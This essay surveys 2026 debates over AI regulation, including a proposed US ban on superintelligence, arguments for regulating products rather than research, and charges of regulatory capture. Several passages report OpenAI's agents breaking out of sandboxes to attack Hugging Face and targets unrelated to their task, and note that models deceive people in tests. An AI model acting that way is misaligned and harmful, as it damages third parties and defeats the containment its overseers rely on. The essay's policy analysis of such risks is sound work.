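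### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, put the demand into legislation. Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026 and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona was one of the original House sponsors. In March, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York had joined Sanders on a separate measure. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presented that measure as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity.

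The September bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban on developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026) explained in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system meets the bill's definition of superintelligence if it outthinks people in most fields or on most tasks, or if it could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment and then bring it about.

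Sanders and Casar narrowed the first definition in the three weeks before they introduced the bill. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could have argued that some models already on sale fitted that description. The version they announced on introduction, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed people across "most domains".

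The pause would apply to advanced AI systems, which the bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about that level or slightly above, so the pause would probably cover every leading model of 2026. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. (Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model through further training.) The pause would start at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its safety rules.

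A permit system would follow, under which a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would submit its plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage. It could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

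The secretary of the new department would adjust the computation threshold each year, with scientific advice from an expert board. This would give one official a lot of power over what counts as "advanced". Presidents choose cabinet secretaries, subject to the Senate's approval, and President Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A secretary who agreed with him could raise the threshold until it covered very little, while one who wanted a permanent halt could understaff the department and never declare it ready.

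Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and assets involved. The sponsors call this a "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

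Some people inside the laboratories support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

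### Where the forbidden research begins

Nobody can confirm that a system meets the definition of superintelligence until it exists, and by then a ban on it has failed. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", but a system able to disempower humanity could presumably resist a government department. In practice, the ban would therefore depend on rules that apply earlier, to weaker systems.

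The bill has two such rules, the computation threshold and one concerning "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar has added the ability to develop new AI in place of humans, which would make the bill much stricter than Amodei's waiting period.

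The reach of a ban on deceptive AI would depend on its wording. Current models already deceive people in tests, so a literal ban on systems that can do so might cover most of the industry. Roll Call describes these provisions as a ban, while the sponsors' summary refers to supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities. Requiring removal would be milder if developers could do it reliably, but that may be hard because a model that learns to write persuasive fiction also learns much of what it needs to lie.

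The computation threshold is clearer, but better training methods would weaken it. If they halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 10²² after ten years. To keep the same abilities out of reach, a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered universities and small firms, or else restrict the discovery and publication of better methods. A ban can begin as a rule for a few giant companies, but it might have to limit scientific inquiry to remain effective for decades, as its opponents fear.

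The pause could also obstruct safety work. Researchers often study misbehaviour by fine-tuning a model to produce it, then trying to train it out again. Read literally, a rule against modifying any covered system would stop them from doing this with the most capable models and stop companies from correcting faults in models already on the market. Amodei wants a slowdown so that safety research can catch up. An exemption for safety research would help, but it would need a definition that companies could not stretch to cover other work.

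The criminal provisions raise a related difficulty. Recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a serious risk, and a developer cannot know exactly what a new model will be able to do. A prosecutor might point out that OpenAI's chief scientist has said so in public. The threat of prosecution would make executives more cautious, which the sponsors would probably welcome, but it could also make researchers reluctant to write down their worries.

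### What would end a ban

The bill's pause could end, at least in theory, but its ban on superintelligence would last unless Congress passed another act to reverse it, as Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. This makes the bill stricter in form than the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which sets out conditions for ending a prohibition.

Gary Marcus, who had asked senators for an AI agency in 2023, opposed the plan because it was a permanent ban that the United States would impose alone. On the day Sanders and Casar announced it, Marcus (2026) wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, until people had much better ideas about regulation and alignment.

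Supporters can point out that no law is permanent, because a later Congress can repeal it if the science changes. But repeal would need majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature, and some legislators would oppose it whatever the evidence. Writing the statement's two conditions into the law would answer much of Marcus's objection to permanence, though somebody would still have to decide when those conditions had been met.

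Another problem with the scientific condition is that researchers would have to agree that superintelligence was safe without having built one, using theory and experiments on weaker systems. If results from weaker systems do not carry over to much stronger ones, as MIRI's argument suggests, they might never reach the required consensus. An advocate of the ban would say that in this case nobody should build superintelligence. This is consistent, but it means that the condition could work as a permanent prohibition.

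### Amodei's objection and the replies

Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. It was clearly infeasible politically in 2026. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Ansari then called for a pause and a ban on the first day of the new session. Bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs, and Trump could still veto it.

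The stronger objection is that one country's ban would leave everyone else free to continue. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, and the sponsors also want to use export controls. Aguirre argues that neither the Americans nor the Chinese would gain from winning a race to build a system that is out of control. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September to prohibit superintelligence, and the campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries, according to Pinsent Masons.

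None of this amounts to an agreement, and the American ban would take effect without one. But Amodei's own plan also ends in cooperation with authoritarian governments, so it faces part of the same difficulty. A halt might be easier to verify than a 60-day wait. Any training run above the threshold would violate a halt, whereas checking compliance with the wait requires someone to know what each new model did inside the company. But a country that cheated on a complete halt would gain more than one that cheated on a modest delay.

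The sponsors also cite the companies' past promises in support of a ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would halt development if they could not make their technology safe, and that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause under similar conditions. If those promises were sincere, the companies had already accepted that a halt could be possible and right, and the remaining disagreement is over who decides when to halt. Casar said that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

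Casar responds to concerns about losing AI's benefits by saying that the bill would not pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. Tom's Guide agrees that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. This addresses the worry that hospitals would have to switch off their software, but it is a less satisfactory answer to Amodei, who expects great benefits from more powerful AI. The pause depends on how much computation a model needs, whatever its purpose, so it would also stop a very large model meant only for biology.

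Advocates can reply that people could still enjoy those benefits later, but extinction would be permanent. This reply is persuasive for a halt that ends once developers can show that their systems are safe, although some patients would die waiting for treatments. It is less persuasive for the bill's permanent ban, because any benefits that only superintelligence could bring would never arrive unless Congress later changed the law.

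## The case for regulating products and leaving research alone

Some people who oppose a halt also oppose Amodei's milder rules, because they think the law should begin when a company offers a product to the public. In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an online discussion reported by VentureBeat that he was "all for regulating products" but saw no point in regulating research and development. He thought such rules would only reduce the knowledge that people need to make the technology better and safer. Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, who joined him in the discussion, also accepted some regulation but thought a government-imposed pause would do significant harm.

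People who take this position usually mix three arguments: that it is too early to write rules, that harm comes from using AI rather than from building it, and that AI spreads slowly enough for society to adapt. These arguments need separate treatment because different facts would refute them. The claim that it is too early can be right one year and wrong the next, but if harm requires a user, that is true of every model, however capable.

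### Whether it is too early

Two days after Musk addressed the governors in July 2017, the robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks answered him before an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas," he said, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. Brooks was partly mocking Musk, but he had a serious point. Teslas were on the road, so an official could identify what their software did and require changes, which nobody could do for the AI that Musk feared. Brooks added that the people giving such warnings did not work in AI themselves. Some who give them now do, including Amodei and Pachocki.

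Brian Krzanich, then chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, went further at the Web Summit conference later that year. "What would you regulate around artificial intelligence today?" he asked, as quoted in Verdict AI's *From the Influencers*. He thought any regulation would be too early because AI was at its "beginning stages", a position that, taken literally, would also have ruled out regulating the Teslas.

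Musk told the governors that a regulator would tell developers to "make sure this is safe and then you can go—otherwise, slow down", as quoted in Reason's *Elon Musk Is Wrong about Artificial Intelligence and the Precautionary Principle*. But an inspector visiting a laboratory in 2017 would have had no way to tell a safe program from an unsafe one, so Brooks and Krzanich had the stronger argument at the time.

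LeCun made the same case in October 2023, telling the Financial Times that regulating AI then would be like regulating jet airlines before they were invented. According to Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us*, he said that no AI system could yet learn as well as a cat, and that human-level AI would need several conceptual breakthroughs.

The comparison has some force, because much of aviation law consists of lessons about particular machines. After two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin. Someone writing rules for jets in the age of the biplane would not have thought of that, and might have strictly regulated something that turned out not to matter. Stanford CIS's *Powerful Lobby Group Wants to Keep AI Unregulated* reproduced a comment in which Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California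 Polytechnic State University, described this danger as "betting on the wrong standards", though he added that public safety counts as well as commerce.

LeCun expects regulation to set the wrong standards partly because he thinks language models will be replaced. He said in 2023 that future AI would not follow the same blueprint as ChatGPT, and in January 2026 he was still saying that large language models would never reach humanlike intelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported. If he is right, a law written for today's models would regulate systems that will never reach that level. It might also define its subject too narrowly to cover LeCun's current research at his own company, AMI Labs, on a successor to language models.

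Brooks (2017) explained why he found arguments about future AI hard to answer. He imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton would see it glow, play music and display his own *Principia*, and he would have no idea of its limits. He might suppose it could run for ever without charging, or turn lead into gold. Brooks thought people were in the same position with artificial general intelligence. Nobody knew how to build it, so anyone could credit it with unlimited power, and no evidence could prove them wrong.

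Brooks also thought it futile to hope for a mathematical proof that an AI system shares human goals. Large teams working for years could not prove that hackers would never breach a 1,000-line program. He noted that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them. This is a good objection to demanding complete proof of safety before anyone builds anything. The comparison with horses is less reassuring for a machine that might outwit the people in charge of it, because horses did not become more intelligent with each generation.

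Brooks also wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He used this to show how far AI was from improving itself. Nine years later, Amodei wrote that AI models produced most of the code at major AI companies. Brooks may well have been right about 2017, and he did warn that people tend to underestimate technologies in the long run, probably including AI, but his observation no longer holds. Anyone who tells a legislature that it is too early to regulate ought to say what would make it the right time, and neither Brooks nor Krzanich did.

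### LeCun's position after the Hugging Face breach

LeCun did not change his mind about extinction after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In May 2026, before the breach, he called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive" and said they were already making some teenagers depressed, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). On 1 October, after the breach, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun had no worries about it. A French account of his views, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026), adds that he still wants rules on concrete applications rather than on pure research.

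He gives two main reasons for his calm. One is that AI will reach the intelligence of a rat and then a dog before that of a human, so people will see human-level AI coming. The other is that engineers will give AI systems precise objectives and build guardrails into their structure.

According to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, LeCun blamed the breach on the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He said that the sandboxes were full of holes and terribly designed, and that the agents had done exactly what their operators asked. He considered such incidents entirely preventable and said that several AI laboratories did not understand cybersecurity well enough.

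Amodei disagrees about what the agents were doing and says they attacked targets unrelated to their task. But if LeCun is right, he has identified something definite for a rule to change, which Brooks and Krzanich found missing in 2017. A legislature could require developers to have outside specialists attack a sandbox before any agents go into it. This rule would not depend on a theory of superintelligence or an opinion about extinction. It is also odd to cite a preventable accident against regulation, because most safety law is meant to prevent accidents.

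His explanation of the breach also weakens his second reason for calm. Developers will have to build the guardrails he expects, and he has just said that several developers cannot build a secure box.

LeCun's comparison with jets has a similar problem because it assumes that nothing dangerous exists before the product does. A jet that exists only as a design cannot crash, and in 2017 the AI that Musk described had not even been designed. But a trained model under test is more like a prototype in flight. In the United States, a manufacturer needs a special certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before it can fly an experimental aircraft, long before any passenger buys a ticket. The comparison therefore seems to support a rule on testing.

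The argument that regulation is premature does apply to detailed engineering standards for a superintelligence. Nobody knows how one would be designed, so a law that set such standards would probably choose the wrong ones. General duties to contain a model, guard it and report what it does are not open to the same objection. The distance to human-level AI also does not settle whether to prepare for it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, said in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" artificial general intelligence.

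### Development and use

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a case that does not depend on AI being weak. Unlike LeCun, he was willing to suppose that AI might become the most powerful technology in history. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) replied to the academic paper by Anderljung and colleagues that proposed registration, and possibly licences, for frontier models.

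Howard reasoned that a model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns other numbers, and that it does nothing until somebody connects it to a system that can act. He concluded that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". He also thought that nobody could make a general-purpose model safe in itself, just as no manufacturer could make a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. In his view, the law could only try to make the model's uses safe.

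He did want some regulation of AI, including strict rules for high-risk applications such as medicine and liability for people who do harm with a model. Anyone planning to connect AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks and audits in advance. He also wanted to protect the infrastructure itself. He wrote that if a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing every such printer would be a big job, but much smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers.

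Howard then asked what rules on development would do in two possible futures. If AI reaches a limit well short of superintelligence, the rules are unnecessary and help established companies somewhat, which he thought society could live with. If AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, a few companies have full access to the best models while everyone else uses a restricted service. The companies use their models to build better ones, which widens the gap, and criminals and governments try to steal what they cannot build. He feared the rules would be most dangerous in the future they were meant for, and he preferred to give many people powerful AI so they could defend themselves.

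This is a serious objection to licences, because a licensing board decides who may build the technology. It is a weaker objection to requiring developers to report training runs or secure sandboxes, because anyone willing to take those precautions may still build a model.

Others have applied the distinction between a technology and its uses to weapons. At a conference in Cannes in February 2024, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that humanity had already decided to handle some technologies, such as human cloning, with special care. Wodecki (2024) reported in *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* that Francesca Rossi, IBM's head of AI ethics, rejected the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. She argued that a nuclear weapon is one specific application of a wider technology, whereas people can apply AI in many ways. She and LeCun agreed that governments could regulate deployments and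 products, but that restricting research could make AI less safe, since research is a way to reduce the risk. Brooks had made a similar argument about killer drones in December 2017. He wrote that engineers could build them without anything specialists would call AI, so people who disliked what such weapons do should try to ban that rather than the technology.

Rossi's distinction fits nuclear physics but not all of nuclear law. Governments leave physicists free to publish a great deal, and they ban or restrict weapons. But they also control uranium enrichment, which falls between research and weapons, because producing enough enriched uranium is much of the difficult work of making a bomb. Supporters of pre-release rules see large training runs in much the same way.

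A related objection is that AI is not one thing and its risks vary. A spam filter and a surgical robot, for example, need different rules. For this reason, a Stanford University study panel thought attempts to regulate AI in general were misguided, and *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes the panel with approval. But hardly anyone now proposes a law on all AI research.

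### When the developer is the user

Howard's premise is correct about a file of weights on a disk, which harms nobody, but developers also use models during development. To produce an agent, a developer gives a model tools, lets it attempt long tasks and adjusts the weights according to the results. It then tests the agent against targets that resemble real ones. By Howard's own definition, the model is already in use, because it is connected to a system that can act. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not serving customers. Howard was writing in 2023 about models that mostly answered questions in a chat window, and it was more reasonable then to think that use came after development.

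The principle that law should govern use still holds, provided the law counts the developer as a user. Howard wanted people to disclose that they were connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure. The same principle would require a laboratory to tell a regulator before it gave experimental agents a possible route to the internet. Amodei's waiting period before a new model is allowed to help build its successor is also a rule about use. Howard noticed in 2023 that better AI helps to build better AI, but he treated this as a path to monopoly and paid much less attention to the risk that the companies would lose control of the process.

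"Regulate use, not development" and "regulate products, not research" have different implications for an agent that a company runs only for its own purposes, though the two slogans are often treated as the same. Such an agent is in use but is not a product. If LeCun and Rossi meant deployment to the public, they would leave it unregulated, while Howard's reasoning about where harm comes from would cover it. If the aim is to prevent harm to outsiders, Howard's distinction is the better one, even though he did not expect the boundary between development and use to fall inside a laboratory.

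Theft is harder to fit into the argument. Howard pointed out that anybody who obtains a model can easily copy it, and that thieves would try bribery and blackmail to get it. The thief would be the user who did the harm, but the police may never find him, and only the developer can guard the weights beforehand. A law that applied only after misuse would therefore come too late. Publishing the weights would remove the need to steal them, but it would also give the model to anyone who would have stolen it.

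The distinction still protects much research. A mathematician who proves a theorem about learning, or a student who trains a small model to classify photographs, has not connected anything to the world. A government that wanted to restrict their work would need another argument, probably about what others could later build with the results.

### Slow spread and resilience

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they meant that people could remain in control of AI and that it would change society over decades. They still considered it important, comparing it with electricity and the internet. They distinguished between inventing AI methods, developing useful applications and adopting them. Adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change their habits. Factories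 took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, partly because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work.

Brooks had made the same observation in 2017, writing that specialists imagine a new AI system will quickly change the factory floor or the supply chain, when almost all such innovations take "far, far, longer" to spread than the specialists expect. Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* quotes the passage.

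Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to pursue resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, rather than nonproliferation, which would keep powerful AI in few hands. They gave the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The model lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so limits on the model will not do much, whereas email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud. In an earlier analysis, which Howard cites, they warned that licensing might leave the world dependent on a few similar models with the same weaknesses.

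They were right that ordinary organisations adopt AI slowly, and this is a good reason not to rush laws about AI in hospitals or schools. Governments have some time to observe harms that come through adoption, such as job losses, and respond to them. Howard also thought that society had time, citing a 2023 estimate by two forecasters that the chance of transformative AI by 2043 was below 1 per cent. But in the same essay he expected increasingly fast development cycles and wrote that no data allowed definite predictions, so it is hard to see how he could rely on so small a number.

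One developer with one badly contained model is enough for an attack on a computer network, even if nobody else has adopted the technology. AI research can also be automated sooner than the rest of the economy, because the companies doing it know the technology well and have strong reasons to use it. The factory examples from Brooks and from Narayanan and Kapoor provide little guidance about how fast a laboratory can change its own work.

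Slow adoption also affects defences. A hospital that takes ten years to make good use of AI may take nearly as long to replace its old software, and an attacker need not wait for it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders also have AI and companies can use it to find their own weaknesses first. Some will, but the outcome depends on whether the slowest important organisations can repair their systems before somebody attacks them, and slow adoption is a reason to worry about them.

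Resilience is worth paying for whatever one believes about superintelligence, because better-protected networks would withstand both criminals and stray AI agents. This is a reason to do more than regulate laboratories, but it counts against regulating them only if the defences can be ready in time, or if the rules would weaken the defences, as Howard thinks licensing would.

### Relying on liability and the market

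The Trump administration's opposition has more to do with China than with any line between research and products. In September 2026 the president called the renewed fears about advanced AI a "hoax" during a phone call, filmed on stage, with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. He said that America must not slow down and lose its lead, according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* That argument would also count against strict rules on products, and he offered no evidence on the call that the fears were false.

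David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, supported the plans of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down but said they did not need a law to do so. He argued that a company faces "massive product-liability exposure" if its product enables a truly damaging cyberattack, and that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. He added that if the companies did not want to build superintelligence, they could simply agree not to. Altman partly agreed, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before starting work on safety.

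Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument from incentives that month, saying that companies had good reason to fix agents that ignored instructions because people would not want them. According to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, Meta had delayed its own Muse model from April to September to meet its safety standards and had not asked its rivals to do the same. The delay is evidence that a large company will sometimes postpone a release for safety without a law requiring it.

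However, customers will abandon an agent that deletes their files, but they can't react to what a company's unreleased agents do, because they don't see it. Product liability has a similar limit, because a company whose network is damaged by an escaped agent did not buy that agent. It might sue the developer for negligence, and Howard would agree that a negligent toolmaker should pay, but it would first have to find out whose agent it was.

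Huang told CNBC that companies should innovate as fast as possible but "never innovate so fast as to release unsafe products". He saw no need for new laws to help them do their engineering properly before release. Most people would accept his standard for products, but meeting it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the agents that carried it out.

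## The charges of self-interest and distraction from present harms

David Sacks trusts the market to keep AI companies careful, but he distrusts their reasons for asking for regulation. He and other critics say that the largest developers want rules that only they can afford to follow, and that their warnings also advertise their products. Another group of critics, many of whom study discrimination and labour, complain that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI already harms. Both complaints could be right even if the danger is real, because a company can profit from a true warning, and that warning can still draw attention away from present harms.

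### LeCun's charge

Yann LeCun has warned since 2023 of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. That year he accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, of lobbying for rules that would favour their companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. He added that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell were giving the lobbyists ammunition. He himself feared that a handful of American and Chinese companies would control AI, which he thought would threaten democracy and cultural diversity. He found it "incredibly arrogant" of the leading companies to claim that only they could be trusted to develop AI safely, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*.

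By November 2026, LeCun's main target was Dario Amodei. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". Amodei had said in July that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He has also argued since 2023 that a developer who publishes a model's weights loses all control over it. LeCun could be wrong about Amodei's motives and still have reason to worry. Developers who published weights could not comply with a law that required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, even if the law never mentioned open weights.

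LeCun has financial interests of his own. In 2023 he worked for Meta, which gave away its Llama models and could hope to make money from services built around them. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that his new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. The company would benefit from a law that left research unregulated. The Decoder argued in 2023 that he was speaking from conviction, since a researcher of his standing could choose his employer. That seems fair, and the same reasoning applies equally to Hinton and Bengio.

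### Investors and smaller firms

Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) gives an admiring account of his campaign. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. He called it a "DMV for AI" because he expected every model to wait in line for testing, as American drivers do for licences at state DMV offices. He had acknowledged in May 2025 that loss of control was a legitimate worry, but he thought Anthropic exaggerated it far beyond the evidence.

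Investors in startups make a broader complaint. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the greatest threat to small technology companies. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI regulation push a 'dangerous' bid for oligopoly*, Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, said in 2026 that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing was "very dangerous" and could give an oligopoly control of policy. Lonsdale is an investor in Anthropic and should profit if the push succeeded, but he also has money in many other technology companies.

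Opponents of regulation also spend heavily, so if self-interest discredits a position on regulation, it discredits theirs too. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, an article in a campaign group's publication, Johnston (2026) reports that the venture capital firm was spending tens of millions of dollars to influence AI policy. It helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a political fund that can spend without limit on elections, and successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws.

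### Who pays for a rule

The economic argument for capture starts from fixed costs. Suppose a rule requiring audits, extra security and staff to write reports cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $40 billion, but 10 per cent for one with revenue of $200 million, which could easily be its whole profit. If the two compete for the same customers, the larger one might welcome the rule even if it made nobody safer.

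If companies with revenue below $500 million were exempt, the small company would pay nothing until it reached that figure, when the cost would be 4 per cent of its revenue. California's SB 53 works roughly like this, since its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A startup that can pay for such a training run can probably pay for an audit. The charge that only giants could afford the rules is therefore weak against these two bills. It is stronger against a licence for every developer above a fixed compute threshold, because smaller firms would cross the threshold as training became cheaper.

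Large companies can also use rules against each other. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes this argument about embedded evaluators, whom Amodei has agreed to admit to Anthropic and wants governments to impose on its competitors. In the illustration above, a company that already spends the $20 million voluntarily loses nothing when the law makes its rivals spend it. Il Foglio cites the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers for profit. Il Foglio thinks Amodei is both preacher and bootlegger.

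But a sincere company would make the same request. If Anthropic believes that evaluators are necessary and that careful companies lose business to careless ones, it will admit evaluators and then ask for a law that binds everyone. The request is therefore weak evidence of its motives, and what companies do about particular bills is more informative.

Large AI developers do not lobby as a bloc. In 2026 Anthropic supported AI safety provisions in a Massachusetts bill while OpenAI wrote to lawmakers to object, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. If strict rules simply favoured large developers, OpenAI would have had reason to support the provisions. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weaker evidence that it is willing to sacrifice anything. Its endorsement noted that other large developers already had similar safety practices, and praised the exemptions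 for startups. Such a law requires little change from large companies, but it does not keep small ones out either.

Rules can also favour companies that are behind. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis observed that the 2023 pause letter was aimed mainly at OpenAI and would have given its competitors time to catch up. Musk signed the letter and started his own AI company the same year.

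### Whether fear sells

The charge that warnings about AI serve as advertising became more pointed as the companies prepared to sell shares to the public. AFP reported in The Standard in September 2026 that some sceptics thought the warnings made AI look powerful and worth a large investment. According to Wilcox (2026), in the hostile opinion column *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. Nobody has shown how much of that valuation, if any, came from fear of AI.

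LeCun himself disagrees with the advertising charge. He told Forlini that the talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". In the same interview he called Amodei "completely deluded", which is hard to reconcile with his accusation, seven weeks later, of a long-running scheme to outlaw open models. Perhaps the warnings put off customers but impress legislators, and people often believe what suits them. But if a company persuades a government that its models are dangerous, the government may stop it from selling them. According to AFP, national-security concerns had already delayed recent releases by Anthropic and OpenAI.

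### The leaked Anthropic bill

When Anthropic published a framework for AI law in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, and many AI safety advocates instead criticized the company for proposing rules that were far too weak.

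The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

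The requirement that harm be "imminent" may be a greater obstacle than the billion-dollar requirement. If Pachocki cannot predict which abilities OpenAI's next models will have, an official would struggle to prove to a judge that they were about to cause harm.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, described several other weaknesses. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the independent evaluators. The judge would have to consider how an order might hurt the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define a safe model. Because the bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53, only Congress could tighten the rules later.

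Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reported that the companies would pay the evaluators, provided that the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He still called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was much angrier. He thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does, partly because it seemed designed to stop states and their courts from suspending a dangerous model.

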